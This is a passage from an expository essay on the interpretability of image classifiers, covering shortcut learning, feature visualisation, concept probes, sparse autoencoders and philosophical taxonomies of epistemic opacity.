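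The same thing happened by accident in a medical case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia. They used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept a third set, from Indiana University's hospitals, for testing. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with about 1% of those from each of the other two sources.

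Zech and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. To find out why, they trained a network to identify the hospital system instead of the disease, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined set. So a network could do well by recognising X-rays from Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was more common, and giving them higher scores.

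Zech and colleagues then selected the training images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The network's results improved at those two hospitals but not in Indiana. One cue they identified was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray field, whose appearance differs between sites. Radiologists see these tokens on every image and have no reason to count them as evidence of disease.

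The hospital cue meets the same criteria for representation that apply to a dog's ears. It carries information about where the X-ray comes from, and the results for varying proportions suggest that the network uses it. The network also usually identifies the hospital correctly. It errs in treating the hospital as evidence about a patient's lungs, although the hospital was good evidence in the training data.

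Networks also learn shortcuts from large, standard datasets. In *Do ImageNet-trained Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found that both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet can identify classes from certain sets of Fourier waves alone. These frequency shortcuts mostly matched texture. They improved performance on new test sets that preserved texture and reduced it on drawings and other renditions that did not, so a network can pass a test on unfamiliar images and still depend on a shortcut.

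### Real property, artefact or error?

Buckner suggests that useful but unfamiliar patterns could be artefacts, which are products of the way a system processes its input and can still be good predictors. Participants in the debate over adversarial examples had assumed that such patterns were either signal or noise. The relabelling experiment is evidence that many of them are not noise, but Buckner warns against concluding that they must be real properties of the objects.

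A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the sun was and how bright it was, but there was no ring of coloured discs in the sky. Similarly, in Fourier analysis, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots on either side of it, and adding more waves only moves the overshoot closer to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal there. A network's layers might likewise generate patterns that predict "frog" but do not correspond to anything about frogs.

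Buckner mentions birds with four types of colour receptor, compared with three in most people. Plumage that looks uniformly dark to a person may look strikingly patterned to the bird. The pattern is real, so people's inability to see a feature is not evidence that the feature is an artefact.

This question is related to an old puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. All emeralds examined so far fit "green" and "grue" equally well, yet people use only "green" to predict the color of future ones. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that has mostly served them well. Buckner points out that this gives people a reason to trust "green" but doesn't imply that every unnatural category will fail, and networks may have found some that work.

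He proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real features:

1. Researchers can trace which design choices produce which patterns. They did this for the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images, which came from the spacing of the filters.
2. They can check whether very different methods find the same pattern in the same data.
3. They can intervene. Buckner used to get migraine auras whenever he cycled through a certain sunlit forest in Germany, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the aura would have changed nothing about the trees.

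The evidence so far partly meets the second test. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images, and the original attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images. But all five learned by gradient descent, so they could share an artefact. Yousefzadeh and Huang (2020), in *Using Wavelets and Spectral Methods to Study Patterns in Image-Classification Datasets*, used no network. They decomposed CIFAR-10 mathematically and found patterns much stronger in dogs than in cats, or the reverse, and the link to the classes disappeared when they shuffled the labels. This shows that the data contain class-specific patterns, but not that classifiers use these particular ones. The small human bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured is further evidence, since human vision is a very different system.

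The third test is harder to apply to photographs, because changing a picture does not change the animal in it. Altering an image's fine ripples changes the label and leaves the dog as it was, but so does painting over the dog's ears in the photograph. The test gives a clear result for the X-rays, because moving a patient from Mount Sinai to Indiana would not cure pneumonia. The network still correctly detected the hospital, which is a real property of the image's origin and not noise or an artefact of the network. This suggests splitting Buckner's question into whether the pattern corresponds to anything outside the network and whether it is relevant to the label. Buckner partly concedes this when he says that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose of the investigation.

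### How much of this supports Humphreys?

Humphreys argued that a network's representations may have features that match no familiar concept. The relabelling experiment is good evidence for this. It shows that networks readily learn some patterns that have no everyday name, and that these patterns are informative enough to train a network to recognise frogs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as classifiers depend on such patterns, no explanation of their decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

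That claim is about the concepts people have now. The evidence gives little support to Humphreys' further suggestion that some representations may be permanently unknowable. The people who used the classifier did not know about the hospital cue until Zech and colleagues looked for it, but an ordinary phrase is enough to describe it. Jo and Bengio's fine detail has no everyday name, but a Fourier transform specifies it exactly. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with television static, participants got better at matching images to labels over only eight trials. The non-robust patterns in CIFAR-10 are the hardest to understand. Researchers can produce them, measure how well they predict each class and train networks to avoid them, but they cannot say what a frog's pattern has to do with frogs.

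## What has been found inside trained classifiers?

Relabelling and filtering photographs can show that a classifier depends on certain patterns, but not where in the network it tracks them. To look inside the network, researchers record or change its activations and try to find a description that fits a unit, a group of units, or a direction in activation space.

Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, tested how much of a photograph survives at each depth of a network. He ran a picture of a dalmatian through ResNet-50 and recorded one layer's activations. He started from random pixels and adjusted them until they produced nearly the same activations. For an early layer, the result was a near-perfect copy of the photograph. For the later layers, it was a cartoonish dog with a recognisable head and nostrils but a new pattern of spots. An untrained ResNet-50 lost the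 original spots at the same stage, so training did not cause the loss, but only the trained network filled in new ones.

States that track depicted content should behave roughly like this, changing little between dalmatians with different spots. But the experiment does not show what any particular activation stands for.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares activations with outlines drawn by people. It needs photographs in which annotators have marked the regions that show, for example, grass, a wheel or an airplane. A program runs these through a convolutional network, takes the activation map of one filter, and marks the region A where the activation is highest. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, explains how the method then compares A with the annotators'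 region C, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = (area in both A and C) / (area in A, in C or in both).

The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. They found units for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. These matches were not random, because mixing the units made the alignment worse. Räz (2023) reports in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that one of Bau and colleagues' networks had learned to detect airplanes although its task was to label scenes. Detecting airplanes presumably helped it recognise airfields and hangars.

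The philosopher Freiesleben finds these matches weak. Even the best examples have an IoU of at most 0.3, which he reads as a match of only 30%. That reading is a little harsh, because two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.3 share 46% of their area. At the threshold of 0.04, however, such regions share less than 8%, and only a small fraction of units reached even that threshold in the network with the most matches. About three quarters of the concepts matched no unit in that network, while "airplane" matched 37.

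A match is also no evidence that the network uses the unit. Freiesleben's definition says that part of a model represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. In a follow-up study, Bau's group removed units and found little effect on overall accuracy, but performance on individual classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This does not follow if the 8% comes from removing one unit at a time, because the network could do without any one of 37 similar units but still need the group.

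Räz also objects that the program picks the best match from a fixed list of concepts, which may not include the right one. He compares this to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument in the philosophy of science, that the best of the available explanations may still be false. People could inspect the highlighted regions themselves, but the same region usually fits several descriptions. Räz suggests that the network may be tracking a "shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see an airplane.

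### Pictures that excite a unit

Feature visualisation does not need a list of concepts. A program starts from random pixels x, calculates how a unit's activation a would change with each pixel value, and repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x.

Feature visualisation adjusts an input image to increase a chosen activation, much as an adversarial attack adjusts one to increase the loss. Chris Olah and colleagues popularised the method in 2017. The images show edges, lines and textures for early layers, and dreamlike versions of objects such as balls and buildings for later ones.

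Without further constraints, the procedure tends to fill the image with fine, repetitive patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore add constraints that suppress these patterns, and keep the constraints that give the most intelligible pictures. *Feature Visualization*, an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, compares this practice to exploratory analysis in psychology, which can suggest a hypothesis but cannot test it. If researchers adjust a method until its pictures make sense, the pictures are poor evidence that the network's features make sense. The network may even rely on the suppressed patterns, since the relabelling experiment showed that classifiers can learn to recognise frogs from patterns that people overlook.

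In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that feature visualisations can be entirely misleading. They modified networks so that a unit's visualisation showed any image they chose, without changing how the networks behaved on ordinary photographs. They also found that even unmodified networks process synthesised images quite differently from photographs through most of their layers. A unit's response to a synthesised image may therefore reveal little about its role when the network labels a photograph.

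Another difficulty is that some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which features share a smaller number of units. Olah's group ran the procedure three times on one unit, with slightly different starting points and settings, and the pictures seemed to show cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees. Freiesleben doubts that three such unnatural images are enough to show that the unit has any meaning.

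### Testing the pictures on people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people can understand single units. They tested 767 units from nine networks ranging from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that hardly excited it, then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

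When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest network in the study, did at least as well as the newest ones. Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for every network.

The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. In a harder version, Zimmermann and colleagues took the photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still close to the extreme. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised examples it fell almost to chance. The harder task seems fair because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top that might indicate a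 different kind of behaviour. People who can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly may therefore understand little of what it does on most other images.

A later control experiment suggests that even the easy scores were too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what excites it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out whichever photograph resembled the weakly exciting examples. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, so the transformer improved on its control score by about 26 points and ResNet-50 by 23. Small differences between networks in the original study are therefore unreliable,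 including any that favour older designs. The sharp drop on harder photographs is more reliable because it occurred within the same network.

### Tracing a circuit

Activations and pictures show what a unit responds to, but not how the network computes the response. To learn how, researchers study circuits, which are groups of units and the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a car detector in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. The detector's weights combine earlier units for windows, car bodies and wheels, with the windows at the top and the wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs.

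The best-known circuit in InceptionV1 detects curves. Each of its units responds to curved lines and edges at a particular orientation. Feature visualisations of the units show curves, as do the photographs that excite them most. Drawings of curves also excite them, and as a curve rotates, one detector's activation falls while the next one's rises. The weights also fit this description, since a curve detector adds up the activations of simpler curve and line units whose orientations follow the arc and subtracts those of units with the opposite orientation.

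The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit. The researchers set all of its weights by hand, using their account of how curve detection should work instead of the trained values. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. Many descriptions of a unit can fit the photographs that excite it, but a mistaken account of the mechanism would probably have produced units that detect something else. The handmade units are not exact copies, though, so the trained ones may do things that the account leaves out. Reaching this level of understanding for a few units also took a great deal of work, and the network has about seven thousand units by Zimmermann and colleagues' count.

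### Concepts as directions

Researchers can easily miss a feature spread over many units if they study units one by one. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets them look for a direction in activation space instead. The user supplies pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the concept vector points at right angles to the boundary, towards the striped side. The program then calculates how the score for a class, such as "zebra", would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. Freiesleben reports that Kim's group found one network relying on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and another associating aprons with women.

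TCAV thus tests whether a classifier uses a concept as well as whether it contains information about it, but the results depend on the pictures chosen as examples. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the vector for "basketball" might stand for the color rather than the object. The method also cannot find a concept that people lack, because nobody could supply the examples.

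Saliency maps, a very common type of explanation, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most for a label. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. Some types of map changed as they should. Maps made by guided backpropagation hardly changed, even though the network could no longer classify anything. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in a photograph without using a network.

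Even when a saliency map depends on the weights, it shows only where the influential pixels are. In the Brown University interview *New tool explains how AI 'sees' images* (2023), the cognitive scientist Thomas Serre describes CRAFT, a method that also extracts the visual concepts behind a label and ranks them. For tench, the concepts included the fish's fins, head and tail, but also the face of a white man, much as BagNets had used anglers' fingers. The fish's torso accounted for about 60% of the weight.

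CRAFT also offers an explanation of why a network labelled a picture of an astronaut "shovel". A heat map had highlighted a shovel-shaped area in the middle of the picture. According to CRAFT, the main concepts behind the label were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear while clearing snow. This explains the mistake better than the heat map does. However, a person has to supply the words "ski pants", and the network may have responded to any thick, creased fabric.

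### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV starts from a concept that the user has chosen. A sparse autoencoder, a method that became popular for language models and has since spread to vision, is meant to find the directions by itself. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each vector of activations e as a sum of a few learned directions:

e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

Each d is a direction, b is a constant vector, and each z indicates how strongly its direction is present. There are usually many more directions than units, but most of the z are zero for any given input. The program computes the z from e with a layer of trained weights, and a typical version learns the weights and directions by minimising

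(squared difference between e and the sum) + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where λ sets how heavily training penalises large or numerous z.

The earlier example of fur and roundness shows why this might help. Every vector of the three units' activations is f × (2, 1, 1) + r × (1, 2, 1). Arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer this description to one in terms of f + r and f − r, but sparsity can. A furry image that is not round needs one direction in the first description and two in the second. If most images are either furry or round but not both, the autoencoder should therefore find fur and roundness. If fur and roundness always occur together in equal strength, a single direction for both is sparser, so the autoencoder would merge them.

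Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list this merging among several known failures. A concept can also be split, as when "striped belly" becomes one direction for stripes and another for bellies. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode human concepts as nearly perpendicular directions that add together. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a decomposition can be sparse and accurate without any of its directions matching a human concept.

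Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three vision transformers and three sets of photographs, giving 27 combinations. In almost all of them, the autoencoders reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the directions they found had describable meanings, the researchers cut each image into 16 patches and had one model write a caption for each patch. For each direction, a language model read the captions and activations from some of the images and proposed a description. It then used that description to predict the direction's activations for other images from their captions. The correlation between predicted and true activations averaged between 0.02 and 0.43 across the combinations. In a control test, shuffling the captions reduced the correlation to about zero.

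A low correlation means that words predicted the activation poorly. This is close to what representational opacity means, but the correlation could also be low because the captions leave out much of what is in a patch. A small survey gives the method some support. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62, but the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, and the images concerned only two directions, which most people described as branches and water. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that several popular measures of interpretability mostly do not agree with each other or with this one, so a study's conclusion may depend on the measure used.

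Klotz and colleagues compared directions with features that people had annotated, such as the markings on birds. They also created pairs of images that differ in one annotated feature, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. If a direction tracks striped bellies, its z should become positive when the stripes appear and return to zero when they disappear. In a check similar to the one for saliency maps, only their own measures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from ones with random weights. Larger dictionaries of directions matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to changes in the images, perhaps because a larger dictionary offers more chance matches. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their test changes the image, not the activations, so it is better evidence of what information a direction carries than of whether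 the network uses it.

Colin and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to six vision transformers and asked people what a direction represented and where it would be active in a new image. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. In the table, a click score of 50 is chance, agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were, and confidence ranges from 1 to 5.

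| Network | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger transformer trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four lowest-ranked general-purpose networks were all harder to interpret than the transformer of the same size trained on labels. People clicked least accurately and agreed with each other least on DINOv2's features but were most confident about them, so confidence is a poor sign that someone has understood a feature.

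Directions active in small, compact regions were easier to interpret. This may be partly due to the task, since a relation between distant parts of an animal has no single place to click. DINOv2 and SigLIP, which had the lowest click scores, were among the best networks at telling apart anagrams made of the same tiles. They may be hard to interpret partly because they are better at using how parts are arranged, though the experiments do not test this.

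### Which patches belong to the same object?

Some researchers look for one specific relation instead of a dictionary of features. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) asked whether vision transformers encode which patches of an image belong to the same object. Psychologists call the grouping of features into objects "binding", and some have doubted that transformers can do it.

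Li and colleagues trained probes on pairs of patches. If x and y are the activations for two patches, the best probe computes

probability of "same object" = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices that differ only in the signs of some rows. The probe multiplies activations from one patch by activations from the other. Self-attention does so too, so later layers could plausibly read the same information. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, and always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

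The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2, 84.2% on a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and 82.9% on CLIP. On MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches, it reached only 76.3%. The architecture alone is therefore not enough to produce the signal. Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2 on an image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe increasingly distinguished each car from the others, but in later layers it grouped all the cars together.

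To test whether the network uses the binding signal, Li and colleagues took the part of the activations that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of each image. This lowered a newly trained output layer's score for outlining individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2, and increased the loss on DINOv2's original training task. Replacing the same part with the average for the correct object raised the outlining score to 37.0. These results suggest that the network uses the signal, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the probe separates binding from other features cleanly, and that they have not shown a causal link between binding and performance on tasks such as outlining objects.

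Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, examined what the signal consists of. The probability that a probe puts two patches of one object together falls with the distance d between them, roughly as

P(same) = a · e^(−d/λ) + c,

where λ is the typical range and c is the level at which the decline stops. For large objects in DINOv3, it fell from 0.74 for neighbouring patches to 0.50 for the most distant ones. Probes also correctly grouped 97.5% of pairs from the smallest objects but only 61.6% from the largest. They were 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class than two of different classes. A simple measure of how similar two patches' activations are showed only about half this effect.

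Some decline with distance is unsurprising, as Singal says, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The part that does not decline seems to depend more on the kind of object than on the individual object. "Same object" therefore overstates what the probe detects. "Nearby, or of the same kind" fits some of the mistakes better, but it does not explain how the middle layers told identical cars apart.

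### Do networks learn human concepts?

Freiesleben argues that networks probably learn both human concepts and other concepts. He defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about. Engineers can reuse the early parts of a trained network for new tasks with little extra training, which would not work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its training set. The TCAV results suggest that some of the reusable features match human concepts, while adversarial examples suggest that others do not. He speculates that most useful concepts are ones that people do not use.

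He does not think networks store human concepts in single units. He cites the low matching scores, the small effects of removing units, and experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who changed training to make units more or less specific to particular classes. Making units less specific sometimes improved accuracy, and making them more specific reduced it. A network can evidently perform well without a separate unit for each concept.

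This part of his argument has held up. Colin and colleagues use sparse autoencoders because single units so often respond to several things. Single units can still be informative, since the people in Zimmermann and colleagues' study did better than guessing, and the curve detectors are a good example. His argument also leaves open whether directions in activation space represent human concepts.

Räz is more concerned with what a concept's name means once researchers have located the concept in a network. He distinguishes a concept's extension (for "cat", all cats) from its meaning, which includes its connections to other concepts, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. He accepts that networks learn some of these connections. A feature for fur, for example, may help identify both cats and dogs. But all the methods rely on people to specify or recognise a concept from examples,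 and any set of examples fits more than one meaning. He relates this to Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the claim that a person's use of a word may be compatible with several accounts of what it refers to.

Räz suggests combining methods and using artificial images to narrow the choice. The paired birds of Klotz and colleagues do this, since they can separate a striped belly from properties that usually accompany it. Some alternatives will remain, such as "stripes" and "regularly spaced dark bands", but many make little practical difference. Alternatives matter when they would lead people to expect different labels for new images, as "basketball" and "orange" would.

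A more pessimistic idea is that a concept may have no single place in the network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. In a fractured representation, the network has separate machinery for things that share a common structure. If the pieces are also entangled, changing one disturbs others that should be independent of it. For instance, a classifier might handle beagles' ears and spaniels' ears separately, and altering how it handles beagles' ears might also affect its response to cars.

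The paper's evidence comes from small networks that each generate a single picture. Networks trained by gradient descent produced the same pictures as networks evolved through people's choices, but had much messier internal structure. Correct output therefore does not guarantee orderly representations, though a network that draws one picture is very different from a classifier that must handle a million. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that the flaw is largely invisible on ordinary test data, so high accuracy would not rule it out. The 37 airplane units could be a sign of fracture, harmless duplicates, or detectors for different parts of an airplane.

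### The best and the worst case

Curve detectors are the best case for reading the content of an internal state. They meet the information condition because their activations track curves in photographs and drawings and change predictably with orientation. They also meet the use condition reasonably well, because later units build more complex shapes from their output through weights that researchers can inspect. Curve detectors can also be wrong. If one responds weakly to a corner, it has misrepresented the corner as a shallow curve. Researchers could check this by lowering the activation and seeing whether later units then respond as they normally do to corners. The description "curve at this orientation" is therefore well supported, but it is much simpler than a category such as "dog".

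The unit for cat heads, car fronts and bees is close to the worst case. Suppose it is highly active only for these three things, and equally often for each. A high activation then shows that one of the three is present, but leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about which. The unit's responses to cars and bees are mistakes if its content is "cat", but not if its content is "cat, car or bee". Its activity does not settle which description is right. Removing the unit would not settle it either, because that might make the labels worse for all three.

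Later layers may have no difficulty telling cats, cars and bees apart, because other units could provide the missing 1.58 bits, as the units for fur and roundness did in combination. The unit would then be part of a distributed representation of cats, and it would be a mistake to ask what it represents on its own. A sparse autoencoder might find a direction for each of the three categories, but researchers would still have to test each direction for information, use and error.

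The patterns that networks use to recognise frogs meet the conditions of information and use, but no one can describe them well enough to say when a response to one would be an error, except by checking whether the picture shows a frog.

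## Which parts of a learning system can be opaque?

Being unable to describe a frog pattern is only one way to lack knowledge about a classifier. A doctor may be unable to read the program, a manufacturer may refuse to release it, and an engineer with the whole file may still not know why training produced these weights. Humphreys' definition of epistemic opacity covers all three cases, since in each someone does not know an epistemically relevant element. Several authors have therefore sorted opacity by which part of the system, or of its making, is unknown.

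### Secrecy, skill and scale

In an influential 2016 classification, Jenna Burrell of UC Berkeley distinguishes opacity caused by the secrecy of companies and states from opacity caused by technical illiteracy, which is most people's inability to read code (DataEthics, *How the machine ‘thinks’*). Another kind affects even skilled people with full access. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) quotes Burrell's description of it as a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

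Burrell divides opacity by its source for a practical reason. According to the blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a central point of her article is that policy should fit the source of the opacity. Laws and open-source software can counter secrecy, and education can teach people to read code, but none of these makes a large network easier to understand.

The main weakness of her scheme is that its last category combines two problems. A network may perform too many multiplications for anyone to follow, and people may not know what one of the resulting activations stands for. The first problem can occur without the second, since a network could consist of millions of edge filters that are each easy to interpret.

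Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, do separate them. They list eight sources of opacity in three groups:

- Architectural sources are complexity and "foreign representation".
- Analytical sources are missing skills, missing tools and a lack of resources such as time or computing power.
- Socio-technical sources are dependence on other experts, lost knowledge and intentional concealment.

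Companies that still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, have a problem of lost knowledge when the people who understood those programs have retired. Foreign representation comes close to what Humphreys called representational opacity. Mann and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. The content may be familiar but in an unfamiliar format, such as "tree" spread over many units, or the content itself may be unfamiliar, as adversarial examples suggest. They recommend methods such as network dissection for familiar content. People may need new words to describe unfamiliar content, or may have to settle for an approximation.

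Mann and colleagues admit that the eight sources overlap. Complexity, for example, is a problem only for people with limited memories, so it could also count as analytical. Mann and colleagues also choose not to distinguish between levels of a system, such as its algorithm and its code.

### Social, technical and mathematical opacity

Andreas Kaminski, Michael Resch and Uwe Küster developed their classification of opacity for computer simulations. Social opacity arises when work is divided among specialists who cannot check one another's contributions. Technical opacity arises when people rely on machines and software whose inner workings they do not know. Mathematical opacity arises from the mathematics of the computation.

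The division is meant to isolate what is new, since scientists depended on colleagues and instruments long before they had computers. The editorial of *Arbeit und Spiel* (2018), the volume of the yearbook *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie* in which their article appeared, describes the article's subject as a novel lack of transparency that comes from combining complex technology with mathematics.

A small sum shows how the two can interact. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it gets 1.004 and rounds it to 1.00, then does the same again, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. In exact arithmetic, the order of addition makes no difference. Kaminski and his co-authors discuss reproducibility for this sort of reason, and they cite a report of computing jobs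 that produced significantly different patterns of flow. Training a classifier involves a vast number of additions, so two machines that run the same training program may end up with slightly different weights.

Mann and colleagues object that the scheme leaves out intentional concealment. Its origin in simulation is a more serious limitation for image classifiers. A simulation usually starts from equations whose symbols stand for known quantities, such as pressure, so people know what the numbers mean even if they cannot follow how the computer reached them. Nobody assigns such meanings to a classifier's activations, and this lack of assigned meaning does not clearly fit any of the three categories.

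### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel considers only the opacity that competent people face even when they have access to the system, which excludes opacity due to secrecy or lack of skill. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists there want to be able to check what it discards.

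She distinguishes three forms of transparency, and opacity is the lack of any of them:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data.

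Climate models can lack functional transparency because programmers have added patches, or kludges, that make the model work but have no basis in theory. Cosmologists discovered a lack of structural transparency when they compared two standard software packages and found previously unknown coding errors. Creel illustrates a lack of run transparency with telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits of the stored data, which reading the code would not reveal.

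Creel separates these forms of transparency because people can have any of them without the others, so they can aim for the one they need. The LIME method, for example, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single case. It might show a doctor that the diagnosis "flu" depended mainly on sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. This gives the doctor some functional transparency for that case, but no knowledge of the code.

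She also criticises two parts of Humphreys' account. She argues that speed is not the obstacle to understanding a computation, since people can inspect a record of it afterwards. She also argues that tracing every step from one input to one output would not be enough to understand the whole program, which may behave differently on other inputs.

Creel's scheme is less clear for trained networks, because they involve two algorithms. Engineers know the learning algorithm, gradient descent, but not the procedure that the network has learned. Creel applies "functional transparency" to both and suggests that others subdivide the category. The same classifier can therefore be functionally transparent in how it learns but opaque in how it classifies images.

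One of Creel's own examples is hard to place among her three forms of transparency. Google researchers visualised what a network responded to when it recognised dumbbells, and the pictures also showed arms lifting the weights. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed that the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell alone. But it also revealed what the network had learned, which belongs under functional transparency. The three forms do not separate out the further question of whether some internal state represents a dumbbell or a dumbbell with an arm.

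### Søgaard's two kinds of opacity

Anders Søgaard proposed a different division in 2023. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. A doctor might explain a diagnosis by pointing to a shadow on an X-ray, which is the kind of explanation inference-opacity prevents, or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms, which is the kind training-opacity prevents. Florian Boge draws a related distinction between how a network changes during training and what it learns.

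Søgaard asks what causes each kind of opacity, since a remedy for the wrong cause would not help. He considers five properties that other writers have blamed. Networks are large and nonlinear, and they work with continuous values. They are also instrumental, in that nobody has defined what their internal parameters mean, and incremental, in that training updates them batch by batch.

To test a property, he takes a model that everyone considers transparent, adds the property, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient to cause opacity. He starts with small decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, and small naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate probabilities for each feature of the input.

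| Property | Test case | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tree or naive Bayes model with a million parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | A small naive Bayes model | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | A small decision tree | No | No |
| Instrumentality | A small tree that uses a compound variable | No | No |
| Incrementality | A two-parameter network trained in batches | No | Yes, if the order of the data matters |

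Size causes inference-opacity because nobody can keep a million parameters in mind. It does not cause training-opacity, since even in a very large naive Bayes model, each parameter is a proportion that someone can calculate by counting examples in the training data.

Small naive Bayes models use continuous probabilities and are still easy to follow, so continuity causes neither kind of opacity. Nonlinear functions can also be easy to follow. Income tax, for example, starts only above a threshold. Søgaard also chains two nonlinear steps, each of which leaves its input unchanged unless it is above a threshold. The first step turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if it is above 15. A reader can work out that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30.

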